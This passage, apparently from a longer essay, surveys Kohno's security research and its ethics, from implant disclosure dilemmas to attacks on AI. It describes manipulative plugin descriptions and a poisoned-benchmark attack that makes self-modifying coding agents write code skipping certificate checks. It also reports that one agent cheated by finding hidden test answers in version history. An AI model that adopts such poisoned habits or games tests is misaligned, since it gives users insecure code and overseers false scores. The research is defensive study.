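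There are two replies to the economic argument. First, it covers only crime for money. A stalker, a hostile government or someone with a grudge does not need to make a profit on average, and the people who shouted abuse through hijacked robot vacuums had no obvious financial motive. The second reply concerns the size of the harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) rejects the rule of defending against every attack as a response to mass financial crime, but accepts it in "high-assurance settings". Brakes and heart implants plausibly belong in that category, since one successful attack could kill somebody.

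Both replies show that a small probability of attack can be worth reducing when the possible harm is severe, but not that a feasible attack is likely. Kohno has generally made only the first claim about present risks. He told University of Washington Magazine that he would "absolutely" get a medical device if he needed one.

The premise that demonstrations persuade people has better support. According to the same article, the U.S. Council for Automotive Research and SAE each set up a task force in response to the car experiments. A demonstration can substitute for the experience of being harmed. It can also lead people to overestimate the risk, because viewers who see a car brake on a stranger's command don't learn how often that will happen.

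### Publication and silence

Publishing a vulnerability can frighten users and help attackers. Halperin's team tried to limit both harms by leaving out technical details and downplaying the story to the press. Keeping a vulnerability secret also does harm, because users cannot make an informed choice, manufacturers feel less pressure, and an attacker may find the flaw anyway.

Whether disclosing a flaw does more good than harm depends on facts that researchers usually don't have. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) lists several. If attackers already know about the flaw, disclosure may not add to the danger, unless the publicity makes them more comfortable using it. If they don't know, the added danger depends on how likely they are to discover it themselves.

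The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the manufacturer first and give it time to fix the problem before telling the public. Kohno and his coauthors, a security researcher and a moral philosopher, describe a series of cases that test this practice. In the simplest, the researchers should clearly go to the company first. In another, the company has no interest in security and would sue to block publication, so a private warning would leave users worse off. A further case adds a doctoral student who cannot graduate if a lawsuit delays the research. In 2013, a real lawsuit stopped a paper from being published at the USENIX Security conference, and the paper did not appear until 2015.

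#### A dilemma about a medical implant

The paper's fullest example of a disclosure problem is a hypothetical that grew out of the defibrillator study. Researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the software, but surgeons are still giving the device to new patients because it extends a patient's life by ten years. In the scenario, nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and the security field would learn nothing from its disclosure. The researchers must either tell no one or tell the government, the healthcare industry and the public.

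Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Here, disclosure would prevent no attacks, because there will be none, but it would leave some patients living in fear and lead others to refuse the device or have it removed. Suppose 1,000 patients hear the news and ten give up the implant. Those ten lose a combined 100 years of life. Kohno and colleagues also assume that most patients would prefer not to know. On this reasoning, the researchers should stay silent.

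Deontological ethics judges an action by duties and rights. Patients have a right to informed consent about what is in their bodies, and they cannot give it if researchers withhold a known defect. The researchers should therefore disclose the defect, even if most patients would rather not hear about it.

The consequentialist answer depends on judging this decision alone. Under rule utilitarianism, another form of consequentialism, the right choice is the one that follows the rule that would do the most good across all cases. That rule could favor disclosure here if a general practice of openness made patients trust their devices and doctors more.

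The dilemma also depends on the assumption that there will be no attacks. If attacks are possible, a consequentialist has to estimate how disclosure would change their number and weigh that against the alarm. A deontologist has to consider the rights of anyone whose device is attacked because of the disclosure. The actual situation in 2008 was easier to judge because the manufacturer was still in business, engineers could improve future models, and the field had much to learn. The scenario leaves out these benefits, so it is not an argument against publishing the defibrillator study.

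Kohno, Acar and Loh do not say which framework is correct, and they warn researchers against choosing an outcome and then finding a theory to justify it. They propose "ethics modeling," a procedure that borrows from threat modeling. Researchers list everyone a decision could affect and what each has at stake. For each option, they then list the benefits and harms and the rights it would respect or violate, both with and without an attacker. The procedure makes the reasoning easier to check, but it cannot supply the missing probabilities. Kohno, Acar and Loh leave ethical decisions under uncertainty about attackers as an open problem.

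### What security researchers do in practice

Kohno also worked on a study of how his field handles such questions. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the papers, but most of those dealt with theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods and reported no specific vulnerabilities.

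Disclosure was the most familiar topic, and 257 papers mentioned it. The premise about publication depends on the balance of risks and benefits, but only 159 papers, about one in seven of those reviewed, discussed that balance. It was still the most common ethical principle in the papers. The interviews suggest that researchers weigh harms and benefits more often than they write about doing so. Several had abandoned projects because they could find no ethical way to carry them out, and a review of published papers would miss those decisions. But the 24 researchers interviewed had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues.

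Many of those interviewed relied on instinct or what they had learned from their advisors. University review boards gave limited help, because they mainly protect people who take part in studies and often lack the expertise to judge a technical attack. In one well-known case, researchers tested, without the developers' consent, whether they could slip flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Their review board decided that the work did not involve human subjects. After an outcry, the researchers withdrew their paper.

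Conference committees also check the ethics of a paper, but they see it only after the experiments are done, when harm may already have occurred. In 2025 USENIX Security began requiring every submission to discuss ethics, and its guidelines urge researchers to consider ethics early and drop a project if necessary. Kohno has helped chair the conference's ethics committee. Many of the researchers interviewed wanted a permanent body that could advise people before they start, but it was unclear who would staff or fund it.

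## Applying the method to AI

In his lecture on the method, Kohno distinguished several risks from robots. Industrial robots can cause accidents. Robots might also "become too smart", which he noted was a popular topic in science fiction. He studied a third risk, that malicious people could control robots, which researchers were not focusing on. In his work on AI, he has likewise mostly studied how people might misuse an AI system or turn it against its users, and has said little about whether the system might develop aims of its own.

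Kohno restated this concern at a 2024 panel, transcribed in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024), saying that new capabilities bring new ways for adversaries to use or manipulate them. When he joined Georgetown in 2025, he said in Emergent Ethics Network's *Renowned computer scientist Yoshi Kohno appointed McDevitt Chair in Computer Science* that AI companies seem to ask what they can do, when they should be asking about the negative consequences and "What should we not do?" That last question goes beyond security because it also applies to systems that work as intended but should not be built.

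Kohno served on an AI safety steering committee at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, in 2022 and 2023. But he doesn't appear to have published a view on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. That doesn't mean he considers those risks small.

### Early attacks and defenses

In his best-known attack on AI, first released in 2017, Kohno and his colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that an image-recognition program classified it as a speed limit sign. They had trained the program themselves, so the experiment showed that physical objects could fool this kind of software, but not that any car on the road would misread the sign. According to Kohno, the study was part of the motivation for GARD, a $70 million DARPA program on defending AI against deception.

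The attack also raised a legal problem. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said at the 2024 panel that the main US anti-hacking law, passed in 1986, is about breaking into computers, which a sticker doesn't do. Calo did not want to extend the law to all trickery, because a traveler who wore makeup to fool an airport's face recognition system could then be guilty of a crime. But he wanted explicit legal protection for researchers who test AI products. Experimental security analysis depends on the freedom to run such tests. Kohno told the audience that he and his colleagues might not have had the confidence to go ahead with their 2003 voting machine study without guidance from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

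In 2023 Kohno, Roesner and Umar Iqbal examined ChatGPT plugins, add-ons from other companies that could help a user plan a trip, for example. The chatbot decided which plugin to use partly by reading a description in ordinary English. Roesner told the panel that they had found one whose description said, in capital letters, to use it for all travel-related queries. By the time she spoke, less than a year after the study came out, OpenAI had dropped plugins in that form, but she said the same issues arose in their successors.

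The group then worked on defenses. IsolateGPT (2025) runs each outside application in its own compartment, with a central component controlling what passes between them. The design borrows from phones and web browsers, which already keep applications apart. It slowed the system by less than 30% on three-quarters of the queries the team tested.

Isolation doesn't settle which data each application should receive. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, may need many pieces of personal information to book a flight, and nobody can list them all in advance. Asking the user about each one could take as much effort as booking the flight. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could learn to answer for the user. They had 205 people train an imaginary future assistant by deciding what it should share in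 different situations. Their program predicted these decisions from each person's earlier answers and from the answers of similar people.

It was right 85.1% of the time, so about one decision in seven was wrong, which is a lot if the data is a passport number. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only the predictions it was most confident about, and fell to 66.9% when it had no history for a user. People may also choose differently when their own data is at stake. Wu and colleagues assumed in their threat model that outside tools might be malicious but that the language model would only make mistakes, so their defense is not designed for a robot that becomes too smart.

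This problem was still unsolved in July 2026. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users could not always control those guardrails. Few of the research systems let users change or withdraw a permission they had given.

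### Contaminating agents that rewrite themselves

Kohno's most forward-looking AI experiment starts from a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. A compiler turns the code programmers write into a program a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to other programs. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself and put the tampering back in. Someone could inspect every line of the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a compromised compiler.

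In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to a self-modifying agent, an AI system that rewrites its own instructions or code to produce its next version. They studied agents that write software and improve in a loop. The agent first attempts a benchmark, a set of scored test tasks. A language model then reads the logs and proposes a change to the agent's tools or instructions. The agent makes the change and tries again, and versions that score well usually become the basis for later ones. The underlying language model stays the same throughout.

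In the threat model, the attacker controls only the benchmark, not the agent or its language model. They might publish a malicious benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one. They want later versions of the agent to write insecure code on ordinary tasks, long after the benchmark is gone. In the main experiment, the insecure code connected to websites without checking the certificates that show they are genuine, so an attacker on the network could impersonate a site. The code otherwise worked normally, so its user would have little reason to suspect anything.

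#### The three systems

Roesner and Kohno chose three research systems with different designs and publicly available code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) wrote new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, a more general successor to the DGM, instead changed their own written instructions.

The original DGM resisted the attack. Its designers had instructed it to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, partly to stop it from gaming benchmarks. Roesner and Kohno got the attack to work only after they rewrote some of these instructions to encourage tools that produce reusable code. They called the change "substantial" and acknowledged that the attacker in their threat model could not have made it. The attack worked on SICA and Hyperagents without such a change. The DGM result is therefore better evidence of what protected the original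 system than of a weakness in it.

After each agent had evolved, the researchers gave it ten ordinary tasks, three times each. They then let one contaminated agent of each type continue evolving on different benchmarks, to see whether the contamination would disappear. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30:

| System and language model | After the poisoned benchmark | After more evolution on clean tasks | After more evolution on general security tasks | After more evolution on tasks aimed at this contamination |
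|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, altered (Qwen3.5-397B) | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA (Qwen3.5-397B) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Agents that had evolved only on clean tasks produced no insecure solutions, so the language models' default behavior does not explain the results. Contaminated agents also wrote insecure code in at least 10 of 15 attempts at tasks that were mainly about something else, such as installing a software package.

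The choice of language model made a large difference. In the altered DGM, the smaller model gpt-oss-120b created an insecure tool in one of two runs but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, made only tools that were safe by default. But in SICA and Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code every time. The researchers ran each combination only once or twice, enough to prove that the attack can work but not to estimate how often it would.

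It also did not work for every kind of flaw. Roesner and Kohno started with five kinds and got reliable results from one. Two others they tried later partly worked. One of those, which allowed an attacker to forge signed data, appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system.

#### Why the contamination persisted

Clean tasks failed to remove the contamination because insecure code passed them too, so nothing pushed the agents to change. The result for the general security benchmark was more surprising, because Roesner and Kohno had added a task to it that tested for this exact flaw. The agents sometimes happened to solve that task safely, which left little pressure to fix the underlying problem.

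Only tasks designed with knowledge of the contamination had much effect. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a milder version that did no damage in the tests, and the DGM added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. A real defender might not know what an attacker had inserted, and so might not know which tasks to write.

#### Partial remedies

SICA already had a safeguard that might have caught the problem: a committee of three AI reviewers considers every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers endorsed making the insecure practice universal because it raised the score. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the system that proposes changes described the practice as a "security anti-pattern", but the instruction remained.

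Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. In the first generation, it approved the bad change on the grounds that the testing environment required it, and half of the agent's later solutions were insecure. In the second, it objected, and all the solutions were safe. A veto that ignores benchmark scores might be more dependable.

They also suggested that designers could tell the system to consider security, or balance any outside benchmark with trusted tests of their own. Ordinary code-scanning software would easily spot this particular flaw, although an attacker could look for a subtler one. Human supervision might also help. Relying on users to mention security did not work consistently, since a contaminated Hyperagents system still wrote insecure code for a task named "secure_fetch".

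The experiment also revealed an unrelated flaw. In early runs of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 found hidden test answers in the files' version history and used them to cheat. Roesner and Kohno told the system's designers, who confirmed the problem and the proposed fix.

#### Why they acted before production use

As far as Roesner and Kohno knew, nobody was using the three systems to write production code, the software that real users depend on. They considered this the right time for the study because the results could still influence designs. Disclosure was also simpler because they had no affected users to warn and could truthfully tell the designers that nobody had expected research systems to withstand such an attack. They sent the designers a draft, asked them to mention the risk on their project pages, and encouraged them to contact anyone who might be using the systems. They were careful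 about tone because they knew that a vulnerability report can distress someone who has put years into a project.

### How much lead time remains

Kohno has also tried to anticipate AI's harms without attacking anything. For *Particip-AI* (2024), he and his colleagues asked 295 people to imagine uses for AI. The participants considered the possible harms of developing each use and of not developing it, then decided whether it should go ahead. They were more interested in personal life and society than in the business uses that dominate the industry, and their worries included a loss of trust in institutions. A survey like this can begin before there is anything to test, and it can identify harms that involve no attacker. But it cannot establish that the harms people expect are technically possible, whereas the experiment on coding agents did so for a much narrower danger.

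By the time Kohno and his colleagues studied AI nudification, people were already using the software to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images without their consent. In 2024 the team published a study of public attitudes to such images. In 2025 they published interviews with teachers about students who make them, and an analysis of 20 nudification websites, most of which explicitly targeted women. They also examined how the sites took payment, which gives payment companies and regulators a place to intervene, though too late to protect the people already depicted.

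Self-modifying coding agents fall between these cases. The three research systems were early in every sense that applied to Kohno's previous studies: they had few users, were still simple, and had no known attacks. Commercial products are further along. Roesner and Kohno point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes much of the code for its own later versions, with people reviewing the changes.

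That review is an important difference because the attack depends on an automated loop that selects what survives by benchmark score. Roesner and Kohno did not test the attack on a commercial agent. The remaining lead time is therefore roughly the time until companies let such a loop run without close human supervision. It could be short, because a company can relax its reviews without designing a new product. Researchers are also moving faster. Hyperagents had been public for about six months when the study appeared, while the defibrillator that Kohno's team tested in 2008 had been on the market for five years.

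Repairs should also be quicker than they were for cars, since a designer can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon. But Collingridge's worry about technologies that become hard to change still applies if each version passes its flaws to the next. The source of a flaw may also be hard to find. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), which Kohno coauthored, traced 2,778 dependencies of 15 families of AI models on datasets, benchmarks and other models. Some of these dependencies were nine steps removed from the final product.

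### The security mindset in AI alignment

Kohno has mostly left the risk of robots becoming too smart to others, but people who worry about it have adopted the "security mindset" he taught. He believes he coined the phrase while preparing his 2007 course, though he says the concept was older and people had also called it "professional paranoia". On the University of Washington course blog, he explained that he taught it because some of the technologies in his lectures would be out of date in ten years, but students could apply the mindset to whatever replaced them.

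Bruce Schneier's essay on the course brought the phrase to a wider audience. The version on his own website, *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), began with a children's ant farm that came with a card to send away for live ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote down. He argued that this way of thinking does not come naturally to engineers, because good engineering is about making things work.

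Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals plan for someone deliberately looking for a weakness. Much of the later argument about AI depends on this distinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he helped create, opens with Schneier's sentence about engineering. It then argues that AI safety has much in common with computer security, because a system smarter than its designers may pursue its objective in ways they never foresaw.

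Yudkowsky developed the argument in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a security professional. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. For example, someone who worries that a thief will steal a file of passwords might encrypt the file. Someone with the security mindset would redesign the system so that it doesn't need to store the passwords, which leaves fewer assumptions that could be wrong. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security professional considers the problem most serious when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices.

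Kohno's interest in new technologies rests on a concern similar to Yudkowsky's, but they have different adversaries in mind. Kohno asks his students to imagine a person attacking a product, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the product itself may find the flaw.

#### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to aligning AI. He gave examples of how machine learning differs from security. Swapping two neighboring layers of a language model does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Making a model larger tends to make it more robust, which is seldom true of secure systems.

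Pope's main point was that training has no adversary. Attackers will study a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks and soon get through almost every time. But nothing in the mathematics of training adapts to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time, so Pope considered such a method close to a full solution. He added that nobody would raise children by trying to prove that they will have exactly the right goals.

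Pope accepted that some users will attack an AI system after its release, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He thought researchers should avoid creating a misaligned AI, and that this task is not adversarial.

In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that even a neutral training process might produce a system that is not neutral. Developers choose the goal and the data before they know what kind of system will result. If only a narrow range of choices leads to an aligned AI, they need the security mindset when making those choices. Pope agreed that this mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists. The remaining disagreement is about how often ordinary training would produce one, which cannot be resolved by analogy with computer security.

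Roesner and Kohno's experiment complicates Pope's position in a different way, by showing that the process by which an AI system improves can have an adversary if an outsider supplies the tests. But the contaminated agents had learned a bad habit and applied it too widely. They were not working against anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI would act against its makers.

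Schneier has since acknowledged that older security methods have limits when applied to AI. In the essay *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025), he, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and colleagues argued that AI makes "weird" errors, and that security measures built around human mistakes will not be enough to deal with them.
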